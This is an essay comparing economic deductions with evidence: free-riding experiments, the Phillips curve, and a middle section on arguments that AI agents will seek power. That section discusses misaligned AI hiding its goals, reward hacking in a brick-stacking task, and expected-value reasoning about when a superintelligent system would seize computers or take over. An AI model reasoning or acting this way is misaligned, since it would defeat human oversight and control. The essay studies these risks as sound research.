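Olson thought the argument held even for unselfish people. A farmer who cared only about other farmers still wouldn't cut his output to raise their prices, because none of them would notice the difference. Olson compared making such a cut to fighting a flood with a pail. This part of the argument is weaker. A $100 gift that brings five cents to each of 10,000 people does $500 worth of good, so someone who cares about the total has a reason to make it even if nobody notices.

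### A game in which keeping always pays

Experimenters usually study free riding with a simple game. Four people receive 20 tokens each and decide, without talking, how many to put in a common pot. Every token in the pot pays 0.4 to each of the four, including the person who gave it. A player who gives *g* tokens, when the four together give *G*, therefore earns

20 − g + 0.4 × G

Each player earns 32 if everyone gives everything and 20 if everyone keeps everything. A lone free rider among three full contributors earns 44, while the contributors earn 24 each. Whatever the others do, a player loses 0.6 for each token given, so a selfish player who understands the rules gives nothing.

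In the currency market, a few traders who wanted easy money were enough to keep the forward rate near its predicted value. The prediction of zero gifts, however, holds only if every player is selfish. Generous players earn less, but they stay in the game.

### What people gave

In *Economists Free Ride, Does Anyone Else?* (1981), the sociologists Marwell and Ames reported twelve experiments they ran by telephone and post, mostly with high-school students in Wisconsin. In the basic version, they gave each student 225 tokens and told her she belonged to a group of 80. Each token was worth one cent if she kept it. If she gave it to the group, the group earned about 2.2 cents, of which her share was less than a thirtieth of a cent. Marwell and Ames also asked a panel of experts what theory predicted, and five of the six who answered said that people would give nothing or almost nothing.

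The students gave 42 percent of their tokens. Students who had played before gave 47 percent. When the stakes were five times as high, the figure fell to between 28 and 35 percent, depending on how Marwell and Ames dealt with a problem caused by inexperienced interviewers. One group of future university students gave 84 percent. They believed they were playing with people from their own dormitory floor and would have to spend the group's earnings together, for example on a party or a hi-fi.

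Graduate students in their first term of economics gave only 20 percent. Marwell and Ames could not say whether economics attracts such people or trains them. More than a third of these students either refused to say what a fair contribution would be or gave answers too complicated to classify.

The payments rose in steps, each time the group's total passed another 2,000 tokens, so a gift could occasionally push the total past a step and earn the giver 55 cents. But a gift of 100 tokens cost a dollar and had only about a one in twenty chance of doing that, so selfish calculation can't explain the giving.

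A better objection from economists was that most of the students had made the decision only once and might have given less with practice. Mark Isaac, Kenneth McCue and Charles Plott therefore had groups play repeatedly. The groups achieved about half of the greatest possible gain in the first round and 9 percent by the fifth.

Isaac, James Walker and Susan Thomas then ran a larger experiment, published in 1984, which varied how much of each token came back to the giver. The table shows what percentage of their tokens players gave.

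| Return to the giver per token | Round 1 | Round 5 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 43 | 26 | 17 |
| 0.75 | 60 | 67 | 57 |

A selfish player would give nothing in either case, since both returns are below 1. The theory is wrong about the amounts but right that people give less when giving costs them more. Self-interest is here a tendency in Mill's sense, one cause among several. Contributions also fall over rounds, though in this experiment the decline nearly disappeared when giving cost less.

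Larger groups did not give less. At the lower return, groups of ten gave 33 percent on average and groups of four gave 19 percent. This contradicts Olson less than it seems to, because in his examples each person's share of the benefit usually shrinks as the group grows, while the experimenters held that share constant.

### Generosity or confusion

When the selfish choice is to give nothing, any mistake looks like generosity. Saijo and Yamaguchi tested for this in 1992 with a version of the game in which each token returned about 1.4 tokens to the person who gave it, so both selfish and generous players should have given everything. Players who saw only a rough table of payoffs gave about half of their tokens, and those who saw a detailed table gave about 72 percent. In the ordinary version, where each token returned 0.7, players gave about 35 percent with the rough table and 18 percent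 with the detailed one. Misunderstanding therefore probably accounted for roughly half of the apparent generosity in the ordinary version.

James Andreoni used a game in which the selfish choice was to give 3 tokens out of 7, while giving 6 would have been best for the group. Players could now mistakenly give too little as well as too much, and they gave 2.84 on average, very close to the selfish prediction. *The Cooperation Puzzle* (Piven and Patel, 2025), a review of twenty later experiments, describes a 2012 study by Burton-Chellew and West that points the same way. Players who could see what everyone had given and earned gave less than players who knew less.

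These experiments show that the usual figure of 40 to 60 percent is a poor measure of goodwill, but they don't explain why people give anything once they understand the game. A selfish player might give in early rounds to encourage the others to keep giving, but this works only if she will meet the same people again. Andreoni compared groups that stayed together with groups that a computer reshuffled after every round. With 50 tokens each, players in the stable groups gave 16.6 on average and players in the reshuffled groups gave 20.7. This is the reverse of what the strategic explanation predicts, though players in the reshuffled groups may have learned the game more slowly.

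### People who give if others do

In *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) asked players how much they would give for each possible average gift by the rest of their group. About a third would give nothing, no matter how much the others gave. Half were conditional cooperators, who would give more if the others gave more. A confused player might also copy other people, so these answers don't prove goodwill.

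They can, however, explain the decline over rounds, as Fischbacher and colleagues pointed out. Suppose a group contains one free rider and three players who each give whatever the other three gave on average in the previous round. If the three start at 10 tokens, each of them sees gifts of 10, 10 and 0, and gives 6.7 in the next round. Their gifts then fall to 4.4, 3.0 and, by the sixth round, 1.3, although nobody has become more selfish. *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding* (Fischbacher and Gächter, 2009) found that most people match others' gifts only in part, which makes the decline faster.

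So in late rounds gifts can come close to zero, as the theory predicts, even though most players lack the motive it assumes. Someone who looked only at the last round would think the theory was right, much as the law of demand seems to confirm that shoppers maximize utility.

*Conditional Cooperation* (Gächter 2007) concludes that voluntary cooperation is fragile unless people can talk, punish free riders or group themselves with others who cooperate. Fehr and Gächter tested punishment in 2000. After each round, players saw what the others had contributed and could pay to reduce someone's earnings. Players did pay, mostly to fine those who contributed least, and contributions rose sharply. In groups that stayed together, players ended up contributing almost everything. A selfish player would never pay to fine someone she won't meet again, so in theory the threat of a fine should have had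 no effect.

This enforcement pushed behaviour away from the prediction, whereas arbitrage pushes prices towards what theory predicts. Punishment doesn't always increase cooperation. It didn't in the experiments in urban and rural Russia that Piven and Patel describe, where players also fined people who had given generously.

Outside the laboratory, the political scientist Elinor Ostrom gathered evidence against what she and others called Olson's "zero contribution thesis". Her cases were mainly shared resources such as pastures, fisheries and irrigation channels, which each user is tempted to overuse. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 let each villager send only as many cows to the summer pasture as he could feed through the winter. A local official fined anyone who sent more and kept half the fine. The pasture lasted for centuries. Ostrom also described failures, including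 Turkish fisheries where no such rules took hold.

Törbel is small and its villagers used coercion, and Olson allowed for both exceptions. But making and enforcing a rule benefits the whole village, so by his argument each villager should have left that work to the others. Paying the official out of the fines solved part of the problem, but somebody still had to set up the arrangement. In Fehr and Gächter's experiment, people enforced cooperation at their own expense.

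### Repairing the theory

Most economists responded by keeping the premise that people maximize utility and revising their assumptions about what gives people utility. The simplest revision adds concern for others. Suppose a player values a token in someone else's hands at a fraction *w* of a token in her own. In the four-player game, giving a token costs her 0.6 tokens and gives the other three 1.2 in total. She should give everything if *w* is above one half and nothing if it is below.

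The others' contributions don't affect this calculation. *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games* notes that the same is true of theories in which people enjoy giving, so neither explanation fits the half of players who adjust their contributions to the others'. For real charities, pure altruism even implies that people will give less when they learn that others are already giving. Frey and Meier (2004), in *Social Comparison and Pro-Social Behavior*, tested this by telling some students that many of their fellow students had paid into a university fund, and others that few had. The students who heard the higher figure gave slightly more often, by 2.3 percentage points, which is the opposite of what pure altruism predicts.

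In 1999, Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed that people dislike inequality. In their model, a player who earns more than the others loses β units of utility for each token of her average lead. If the others all give the same amount and she gives one token less, she gains 0.6 tokens and moves one token ahead of each of them. She will match their gifts if

β > 0.6

She won't give more than they do, because that would cost her tokens and leave her with fewer than they have. If they give nothing, she gives nothing too. The model therefore produces both conditional cooperators and free riders, depending on β.

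The repaired theory fits the evidence much better, but it predicts less on its own. Olson's version predicted from the rules of the game alone that any group of strangers would contribute nothing. To make a prediction with the new version, economists also need to know how many players have a β above 0.6 and what the players expect of each other, and neither can be deduced from the rules. Economists can measure these things in one experiment and use them to predict another, which could show that the theory is wrong. But if they infer a taste for giving from the same gifts it is supposed to explain, the theory explains nothing.

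Olson saw this danger and avoided moral motives in his own explanations, partly because nobody can prove why a person acted. He also warned that a theory counting even charity as rational is "no longer capable of empirical refutation". By his own standard, the original theory was a good one, since it clearly ruled out behavior that was later observed.

The calculation that a gift costs the giver 0.6 tokens is correct, and so is Olson's point that one farmer's $100 hardly matters to the campaign. The mistake was to assume that people want only their own share. Economists assumed this without asking the players, much as arguments about AI move from what would be useful to an agent to what it will do. Some of the experts on Marwell and Ames's panel seem to have doubted the assumption already, since four of them expected people to give more than the theory predicted. The panel's average forecast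 was about 20 percent, less than half of what the students gave.

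## From what would be useful to what an agent will do

In stating instrumental convergence, Bostrom moves from the claim that certain means would help with most goals to the claim that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them, a step much like the one that failed for free riding.

Thorstad distinguishes goal realization, the claim that something would help an agent achieve its goals, from goal pursuit, the claim that the agent will pursue it. Money would help him with many of his goals, he writes, but it doesn't follow that he would rob a bank tomorrow if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Omohundro's chess robot has only one goal, so it has nothing to weigh against the benefits of more computing power. An agent with several goals usually won't sacrifice all the rest for one.

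Even goal pursuit wouldn't be enough to make AI a threat to humanity. Most people pursue money by working for a salary, few rob banks, and hardly anyone tries to gain permanent control over everyone else. Thorstad thinks people don't try this partly because they would expect to fail and partly because they don't want such control. Catastrophic goal pursuit, as he calls it, is the much stronger claim that many intelligent agents would pursue power so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

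The argument he has in mind comes from the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). The paper argues that (1) by 2070, people will be able to build powerful AI agents at a reasonable cost, (2) they will have strong incentives to do so, (3) it will be much harder to build agents with the goals people intended than to build misaligned agents, which have other goals but still look attractive to use, (4) some misaligned agents will seek power over people, (5) this will grow until humanity has lost all control, and (6) that would be a catastrophe. Instrumental convergence supports the third and fourth steps. If power helps with most goals, developers will struggle to find useful goals for which it has no value, and many misaligned agents would want it.

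### An agent with random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow draws the same distinction as Thorstad. Being a billionaire might help him get what he wants, but he won't try to become one, because it would take time he values more and he would probably fail. Some people have told him that a superintelligent machine could acquire wealth at little cost. He answers that a cost is just something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who assumes low costs is already assuming something about the machine's desires. He is only partly right, because a more capable agent would also be quicker and more likely to succeed, whatever it wanted.

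Gallow then tests goal pursuit directly. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires are completely unknown, and asks which of its choices we could still predict. Sia gives a number to every possible world, meaning a complete course of events that includes Sia's own choices. Gallow draws these numbers at random, under three assumptions:

- We expect no world to satisfy Sia better than any other.
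- A world's number is as likely to be a given amount above the average as below it.
- How much Sia likes some worlds tells us nothing about how much it likes the rest.

It follows that Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two acts, so there is no convergence when it has only two options. With three or more, some acts can be more likely than others to be the best choice. Among n acts, each has a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ of being best, which is 25 percent for three acts and about 0.2 percent for ten. The minimum for three acts is 25 percent because Sia prefers a given act to each alternative half the time, and when it prefers that act to one alternative, it is more likely to prefer it to the other as well.

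Gallow found three biases in Sia's choices. One is towards acts that leave less to chance. Suppose that one act leads to a known world, while each of two others is a coin flip between two worlds. The average of two random numbers tends to be closer to the middle than a single random number, so the certain act is more often the best of the three (and more often the worst). If all the numbers come from the same bell curve with standard deviation σ, the standard deviation of an act's expected utility is

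σ × √(p₁² + p₂² + …)

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities of the worlds it might lead to. This is σ for the certain act and about 0.71σ for each coin flip. The certain act is then best about 37 percent of the time, and each of the others about 32 percent. In Gallow's own illustration, the figures for three acts are 38, 33 and 29 percent. So the bias is modest, and it has no clear connection with gaining resources or power. An agent that makes itself more intelligent may even leave more to chance, because it can't foresee what its improved self will choose.

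Sia also tends to keep its desires. Suppose it will have to choose between *a* and *b* tomorrow, and could first change its desires so that it was sure to choose *a*. If it keeps its present desires, it will get whichever of two worlds it likes better. If it changes them, it will get a third world, in which it has new desires and *a*. When the values it assigns to the three worlds all come from the same distribution, keeping its desires is better two times out of three.

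The third bias, towards acts that allow more choices later, can be much stronger. Suppose Sia sees ten prizes, one a day, and the game ends when it takes one. Taking the first prize is best only if Sia likes it more than the other nine, so it will wait nine times out of ten. But this bias can also favour risking death. Gallow imagines a game in which Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. With at most ten rounds, only one of the eleven possible plans takes the safe option immediately. If Sia is equally likely to adopt any of them, it will very probably pull the trigger.

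Gallow concludes that the thesis contains "some grains of truth" but is mostly false. He also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". Someone picking a number between one and a billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is unlikely to pick either.

Critics of an early draft objected that Gallow had left out the most important acts, which are those that put an agent in a better position later. Comparing complete plans in pairs can hide the advantage of these acts. Suppose a traveller can reach ten towns on foot and another ninety only by car. She is as likely to prefer any given walk as any given drive, but there is a 90% chance that her favourite town is one of the ninety, so she will probably start by getting a car. Gallow replied that two of the biases he had identified work against each other here. More plans begin with the useful first step, but those plans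 may also leave more to chance, and he didn't know which effect would be larger.

One critic then described a case meant to avoid both biases. An agent can make a small change to the world at every step, or it can spend the first step on a technology that makes all its later changes bigger. It has the same number of choices either way. Most ordinary goals would surely favour the technology, but under the third assumption, Sia might love a world with a thousand paperclips and hate one with a thousand and one. Giving similar worlds similar values would be more realistic and would probably strengthen the case for resources, but it would mean giving up the assumption of complete ignorance about what the agent wants.

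### What it means to promote a goal

Bostrom's argument also needs an account of when an act promotes a goal. The natural answer is that it does so when it makes success more likely, but Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, asks what baseline to compare against. One option is the chance of success if the agent did nothing. Suppose Artie has applied for a job at Princeton and will get it as long as he doesn't follow up. Doing nothing guarantees him the job, but on this account it doesn't promote his goal, because it can't make success more likely than doing nothing does.

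Another answer is "than if the agent didn't do that particular thing". Suppose an email to either the head of department or the dean would get Artie the job, and he will email the dean if he doesn't email the head. Emailing the head would then guarantee success but leave his chances unchanged.

Sharadin solves this by comparing acts in pairs. Artie promotes his goal by writing to the head rather than to the university's president, who would turn him down, but not by writing to the head rather than to the dean. A reason for acting is then also a reason to do one thing rather than another. Whatever a man called Brett wants, he almost certainly has a reason to cook and eat people rather than cook and eat poison. People need to avoid Brett on that account only if he is likely to face exactly that choice.

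Likewise, nearly any goal gives an AI system a reason to acquire extreme resources rather than none, but AI systems will rarely have only those two options. Sharadin points out that people could prevent them from facing that choice by guaranteeing every AI system a basic income. A reason to acquire extreme rather than moderate resources would be much more dangerous, but many goals don't provide one. For example, someone who wants a stick of gum from the corner shop is as likely to get it with $1 as with $1 million.

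Bostrom's examples are open-ended goals, such as calculating digits of pi, for which more resources would always be useful. Sharadin replies that having vast resources is different from pursuing them, and that pursuing vast resources is harder than pursuing moderate ones and can fail more disastrously. This is true, but the reward may be large enough to justify the risk. Suppose a system can safely calculate a trillion digits with the computers it has. Seizing all the computers in the world would let it calculate a thousand trillion, but if the attempt failed it would calculate none. If it values every digit equally, it should try whenever its chance of success is better than one in a thousand, but if it wants only the first trillion digits, it should never try. So the argument depends heavily on how many AI systems will have open-ended goals, even though Bostrom meant it to work for agents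 whose goals are unknown.

### Comparing positions by power

The philosopher Christian Tarsney thinks there is some truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal, and in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* he tries to state that truth precisely. He considers an agent that moves through a tree of choices and chance events to a final outcome. The more ways it can set the probabilities of the outcomes, the more power it has. The agent maximizes expected utility, and its utilities are random in a looser sense than Gallow's. Any swap of utilities among the outcomes is equally likely, no assignment is ruled out in advance, and the agent is not indifferent to everything.

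Suppose one position offers an agent everything another does and something more. The first position is at least as good for every goal and better for some, so an agent picked at random is more likely to choose it. If it also extends the agent's options in every direction, any agent with preferences will choose it and will accept at least a small risk to get there. Extra money or computing power may come close to this. Survival also roughly fits, because a destroyed agent can do nothing more, while a surviving one could have much the same effect by choosing to do nothing.

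But most real choices involve giving something up, so one position rarely offers everything another does. Tarsney proved that without more information about the agent's goals, no complete ranking of positions by power can predict its choices. To see why, suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any single outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In another, it can make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the others, giving that outcome a 25 percent probability. The table shows the best expected utility that two different agents could get from each position, and from absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome for certain.

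| Agent | Ruling out one outcome | Favouring one outcome | Absolute power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to please (nine outcomes are worth 1, one is worth 0) | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Hard to please (one outcome is worth 1, nine are worth 0) | 0.11 | 0.25 | 1.00 |

The easy-to-please agent wants to avoid the one bad outcome, while the hard-to-please agent wants a better chance of the one good outcome. To predict which of the first two positions a random agent would prefer, we need to know which kind of agent is more common.

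Absolute power avoids this difficulty because no position can be better for any agent, and nearly absolute power is almost as good, so convergence predicts more about agents that could come close to it. Even then, how much an agent would risk depends on its goals. If failure is worth 0, the hard-to-please agent in the table should give up its best alternative, worth 0.25, for any chance of absolute power above one in four. The easy-to-please agent should take no risk if it can already rule out the only outcome it dislikes. Tarsney adds that convergence may predict little in a world like today's, where nobody can hope for nearly absolute power and seeking power is dangerous and requires sacrifices.

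Power in this sense doesn't have to come at anyone's expense. If several friends are ordering a pizza, and each will go along with whatever toppings another suggests, each has absolute power over the pizza. They have to compete for power only if they want different things and won't give way.

### What training for long tasks adds

These models treat goals as random because they are meant to represent ignorance, but developers train AI systems to do particular things. Defenders of the argument think this training will make the missing premises true. In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith concedes that some of his earlier work left instrumental convergence too vague. An AI system with some incentive to seek power won't necessarily seek it, because what it does depends on all its motives and options together. He sets out three groups of conditions. The system must make plans, carry them through and recognize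 that power would help. It must aim at results far enough in the future to leave time to gain and use power. And seeking power must be better, by the system's own standards, than the best alternative.

Carlsmith expects AI companies to bring about the first two more or less by default. The companies want systems that can run a scientific experiment, finish a week-long programming project or manage a company, and such work requires planning, persistence and attention to results. He is less sure how far ahead the systems will look. A system with ten minutes to finish a programming task has no time to break into other computers for extra processing power, even if that power would help, but a system helping a company grow over five years would have plenty of time.

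He finds the third condition much harder to judge, and illustrates it with an employee who could steal $10 million by hacking into her company's payment system. She has about an even chance of getting away with it, but if she did, she would have to live abroad under a false name. Suppose she values her present life at 10, life on the run with the money at 40, and getting caught at −30. Stealing is then worth 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × (−30) = 5, which is less than 10, so she doesn't steal. If her chance of success were 95 percent, stealing would be worth 36.5. Only her dislike of lying and stealing could then stop her, and it would have to lower the value of stealing by more than 26.5.

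A superintelligent system that could easily take over the world in many different ways would have little reason to fear failure. Scruples about one method might not stop it, since it could look for another that they allowed. It would then need to see only a slight benefit in taking over. Carlsmith considers this situation worryingly plausible but thinks that people may well be able to avoid it. He finds the case for power-seeking much less clear for agents without such an advantage, even superintelligent ones.

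Training AI systems for long tasks is therefore a good reason to expect them to pursue goals in a modest way, by gathering the information, money and permissions their work requires. It is a weaker reason to expect them to pursue goals in catastrophic ways, because that also depends on how much weight a system gives to avoiding harm to people and what it could get without harming them.

### Misaligned goals and scruples

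Those who expect catastrophic goal pursuit usually argue that training will give AI systems badly wrong goals. This could happen if developers reward the wrong thing. In an experiment Thorstad describes, developers wanted a system to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, and rewarded it for how high the top of the red brick was when it let go. The system learned to stand the red brick on its end instead. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a far more capable system whose only goal is to cure cancer as fast as possible. It gives everyone on Earth tumours so that it can test millions of drugs.

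A goal learned in training can also go wrong in new conditions. One agent learned to harvest trees where they were plentiful, then stripped the forest in new places. A system with bad goals might hide them, because revealing them would make them harder to achieve.

Thorstad accepts that AI systems will be misaligned to some degree. A system that cared slightly too much about whether people drink green tea would be misaligned, but it wouldn't be a threat. To disempower humanity, a system would have to care far too little about people losing control, or care so much about something else that it outweighed their loss. He doubts that examples from simple systems show that training will go this wrong. He told GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours. It refused on moral grounds.

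That answer shows that the model recognized the objection, but not that it would act on the objection if it had real power and a strong incentive to ignore it. The answer is still some evidence against the idea of a machine that follows one crude instruction literally. Developers no longer have to write a goal as a single formula, and systems that learn from human writing can pick up many aims at once, along with reasons not to lie, steal or hurt people.

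Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is also wary of predictions from first principles. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he criticizes people who treat "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" as proof that AI will destroy humanity. He thinks people who don't build AI systems every day underestimate how often neat stories about AI turn out to be wrong. But a neat story about an AI's scruples could also be wrong. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith acknowledges that the less human-like an AI's motives are, the harder it is for people to predict how they will apply in a given case. A real opportunity to take control would be a new case, and developers could not safely test in advance how an AI would respond to it.

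The free-riding experiments are a reason to take scruples seriously, since many players gave tokens away even though keeping them paid better. But those players had grown up among other people, and AI systems have not, so we can't infer from the experiments how reliably training produces similar restraint. A minority without scruples could also do more damage among AI systems. When a third of the players give nothing, the common pot is smaller, but the others can still contribute. If one AI system without scruples came within reach of nearly absolute power, the restraint of all the others might not protect people.

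## Inflation and unemployment, where theory overruled the data

Data corrected a deduction in the free-riding experiments, but in the late 1960s Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps used a deduction to warn economists not to rely on their data. For decades, unemployment had tended to be low when wages and prices were rising fast, so it seemed that a government could lower unemployment by accepting a little more inflation. Friedman and Phelps argued from theory that the pattern would break down if a government tried this, and in the 1970s it did.

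### A menu for governments

In 1958 A. W. Phillips compared British wages with unemployment over almost a century and found that wages rose faster when unemployment was low, presumably because employers had to compete for workers. Economists call this pattern the Phillips curve. Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow noted in *Analytical Aspects of Anti-Inflation Policy* (1960) that the relationship for 1861 to 1913 fit the later years up to 1957 about as well. Wages stopped rising when unemployment reached 5 percent. At about 2.5 percent unemployment, they rose by 2 to 3 percent a year, which employers could afford without raising prices because output per worker was growing just as fast.

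Samuelson and Solow then looked for the same pattern in American data. At first they saw "points all over the place". The years from 1933 to 1941 didn't fit, since wages rose or held steady despite mass unemployment. In most other years, wages did rise faster when unemployment was low, though the curve seemed to have moved up a little in the 1940s and 1950s. They guessed that stable prices would require about 5.5 percent unemployment, and that 3 percent unemployment would bring inflation of about 4.5 percent. They called the curve through these two points a "menu of choice".

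For most of the next decade, the American economy moved along a curve much like theirs. The unemployment rates below are from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor Force Statistics from the Current Population Survey* (2024). Inflation is the yearly change in the average price level given in *Consumer Price Index for All Urban Consumers (CPI-U), 1960-2000*.

| | 1961 | 1962 | 1963 | 1964 | 1965 | 1966 | 1967 | 1968 | 1969 |
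|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment (%) | 6.7 | 5.5 | 5.7 | 5.2 | 4.5 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| Inflation (%) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.9 | 3.1 | 4.2 | 5.5 |

Only the last year, 1969, looks out of place. Unemployment hardly changed that year, but inflation was already higher than the menu listed for 3 percent unemployment.

### Why the trade-off should not last

Friedman made his argument in a December 1967 lecture to the American Economic Association, published as *The Role of Monetary Policy* (1968). Suppose prices have been stable for years and the central bank starts creating money faster. People spend more, and firms want to produce more. Over the next year, firms raise their prices by 4 percent and wages by 2 percent. Workers who still expect stable prices think they are 2 percent better off, so more of them accept jobs and some work longer hours. Employers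 hire them because labour now costs about 2 percent less relative to the price of the goods it produces.

Unemployment falls because workers haven't noticed that prices are going up. Once they notice, they ask for higher wages, labour stops being cheap and unemployment goes back up. The central bank can keep unemployment down only by producing more inflation than people have come to expect.

Friedman used the term "natural rate" for the rate to which unemployment returns, at which inflation matches what people expected. He thought this rate could change, since minimum wages and strong unions raised it and better information about vacancies would lower it, and by "natural" he didn't mean desirable.

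Phelps (1967), in *Phillips Curves, Expectations of Inflation and Optimal Unemployment over Time*, had published much the same argument a few months earlier in mathematical form. A simple version is

π = πᵉ + a × (u\* − u)

Here π is inflation, πᵉ is expected inflation, u is unemployment, u\* is the natural rate of unemployment, and a is how much higher inflation is for each point that unemployment is below the natural rate.

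Suppose the natural rate is 5 percent, a is one half, and people always expect last year's inflation to continue. A government that holds unemployment at 3 percent then adds one point to inflation every year. In the first year people expect no inflation and get 1 percent, in the second they expect 1 percent and get 2, and by the tenth year inflation is 10 percent. If the government now lets unemployment return to 5 percent, inflation stays at 10 percent because people expect it to. Getting back to stable prices would take ten years of 7 percent unemployment.

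This result depends on expected inflation passing fully into wages and prices. If only half of it did, inflation in the example would be 1 percent, then 1.5, then 1.75, and would never go above 2 percent. The government could then keep unemployment at 3 percent forever with only modest inflation. Phelps acknowledged that a permanent trade-off would exist in that case, though a worse one than the short-run curve suggested.

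We should expect the full effect because people work for what their wages will buy. A worker who is content with a 2 percent raise when prices are stable should want about 7 percent when she expects 5 percent inflation. The deduction assumes little else about her, except that she eventually notices what is happening to prices. We can't deduce from this how long that will take. Friedman guessed that the early gains in employment would last two to five years and that full adjustment would take a couple of decades, but he called this a personal judgement.

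Phelps also explained why the old data looked orderly. Expected inflation had varied only over a small range, so economists had probably been averaging several curves that lay close together. They couldn't tell from their data what would happen if people came to expect much more inflation.

### The first tests seemed to go against Friedman

Solow, James Tobin and Robert Gordon soon tested the claim by estimating how much of expected inflation passed into actual inflation. According to *Short-Run and Long-Run Effects of Milton Friedman's Presidential Address* (Hall and Sargent, 2017), the three economists found that not all of it did, and concluded that Friedman was only partly right and that some permanent trade-off remained.

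Robert Lucas and Sargent himself then found a flaw in these tests. The testers had no direct measure of expectations, so they assumed people expected recent inflation to continue. But in the past, inflation had usually subsided after a rise. Suppose it typically halves each year. After a year of 4 percent inflation, sensible workers will expect 2 percent and ask for 2 percent higher wages. A researcher who assumes they expected 4 percent will wrongly conclude that only half of expected inflation gets into wages.

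This was a good objection, but it removed evidence against Friedman without showing that he was right. A defender of almost any theory can find something wrong with an unwelcome test, as Ricardo's followers did for half a century. Friedman and Phelps waited only a few years for much better evidence.

### The 1970s

| | 1970 | 1971 | 1972 | 1973 | 1974 | 1975 | 1976 | 1977 | 1978 | 1979 | 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
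| Unemployment (%) | 4.9 | 5.9 | 5.6 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 8.5 | 7.7 | 7.1 | 6.1 | 5.8 | 7.1 |
| Inflation (%) | 5.7 | 4.4 | 3.2 | 6.2 | 11.0 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 6.5 | 7.6 | 11.3 | 13.5 |

Inflation and unemployment were now often high together, which people called stagflation. Samuelson and Solow's menu had no point like 1975, when unemployment was 8.5 percent and inflation was 9.1 percent.

The best evidence for Friedman and Phelps comes from the years before the first oil shock in late 1973. Oil became far more expensive then and again in 1979, and it is the obvious rival explanation for the later years because expensive oil raises both prices and unemployment, whatever anyone expects. The menu had already failed in 1971, when unemployment was above the 5.5 percent that was supposed to keep prices stable, yet prices rose by 4.4 percent. Energy had not started the inflation either, since energy prices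 rose by about 6 percent between 1965 and 1968 while consumer prices as a whole rose by about 10 percent.

The jump in 1974 is much weaker evidence. Inflation rose by almost five points in a year when unemployment was also rising. In the worked example, that would require unemployment nearly ten points below a natural rate of 5 percent, which is impossible. Energy prices rose by about 30 percent that year, and in April the government ended the wage and price controls it had introduced in 1971, so firms could make increases they had been putting off. The theory fits the next two years better, when high unemployment brought inflation down as predicted.

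Rising unemployment had other causes too. Leeson (2000), in *The Rise of the Natural-Rate of Unemployment Model*, points out that the share of American workers aged 16 to 24 grew by more than half between 1955 and 1975, and young people change jobs more often. More generous benefits also gave unemployed people more time to look for work. Economists who believe in a natural rate can say that these changes raised it, as Friedman did. But he had admitted that nobody knew how to measure the natural rate accurately, so such explanations are easy to offer after the fact. They can also fail, as when Friedman blamed unions for keeping the rate high and estimates of it then rose in the 1980s as unions grew weaker.

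Some economists think that unemployment itself can raise the natural rate, because people who are out of work for years lose their skills. If so, a central bank can affect unemployment for much longer than Friedman believed. *Friedman's Presidential Address in the Evolution of Macroeconomic Thought* (Mankiw and Reis, 2017) describes this as a minority view and says that most macroeconomists still start from the natural rate.

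Evidence from other times and places makes the case for Friedman and Phelps less dependent on one turbulent decade. In 1973 Lucas compared countries and found that those with high inflation did not have lower unemployment. Alogoskoufis and Smith, in *The Phillips Curve and the Lucas Critique*, studied wages in Britain from 1857 to 1987 and in the United States from 1892 to 1987. They found that the Phillips curve changed substantially twice, when countries abandoned the gold standard in 1914 and when the system of currencies tied to the dollar fell apart in the late 1960s. Both systems had limited how much inflation people needed to worry about, so the theory would predict a shift when each one ended.

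### How much of a prophecy it was

Historians dispute much of the account textbooks often give, in which economic reasoning defeated a naive consensus, starting with its portrayal of that consensus. Samuelson and Solow had warned that their menu described only the next few years. They suggested that high unemployment might lower people's expectations and shift the curve down, or might leave more workers hard to employ and shift it up. Mankiw and Reis think most readers nevertheless believed that the menu held in the long run. Forder (2010), in *Economists on Samuelson and Solow on the Phillips curve*, disputes the common claim that Samuelson and Solow's paper was important in the development of inflationary policy.

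The argument about expectations wasn't new either. Leeson finds almost identical reasoning in works by Ludwig von Mises, Friedrich Hayek and Gottfried Haberler from 1958. In February 1957, the *Journal of Commerce*, a business newspaper, predicted that creeping inflation would eventually reduce employment. Friedman had been making the point since 1949, as Forder shows in *What was the message of Friedman's Presidential Address*. In a problem published in 1962, he asked his students to explain why economic theory gives no reason to expect a lasting relation between unemployment and wage growth.

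Forder argues that Friedman's lecture was mainly a case for central banks following fixed rules, and that Friedman discussed the Phillips curve only briefly on the way to that conclusion. In an early draft, Friedman imagined a central bank aiming for 4 percent unemployment, the American government's actual goal. He changed this to 3 percent in the final version, which would be odd if he wanted to attack existing policy. Forder also argues that no American or British policymaker of the 1960s pursued inflation because of the Phillips curve.

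He makes a strong case that Friedman was not the first to make the argument and was not forecasting the 1970s in this lecture, though Friedman did predict an "inflationary recession" in a *Newsweek* column of October 1966. But novelty affects who deserves the credit and has little to do with how well the deduction performed. Economists had worked out the conclusion before the data showed it, while able statisticians were still finding a permanent trade-off. The argument also doesn't depend on anyone having believed in the menu, because workers who see prices rising will revise their expectations whatever the government's reasons. Leeson describes how the American government paid for the Vietnam War without raising taxes until 1968, and how the central bank let the money supply grow quickly.

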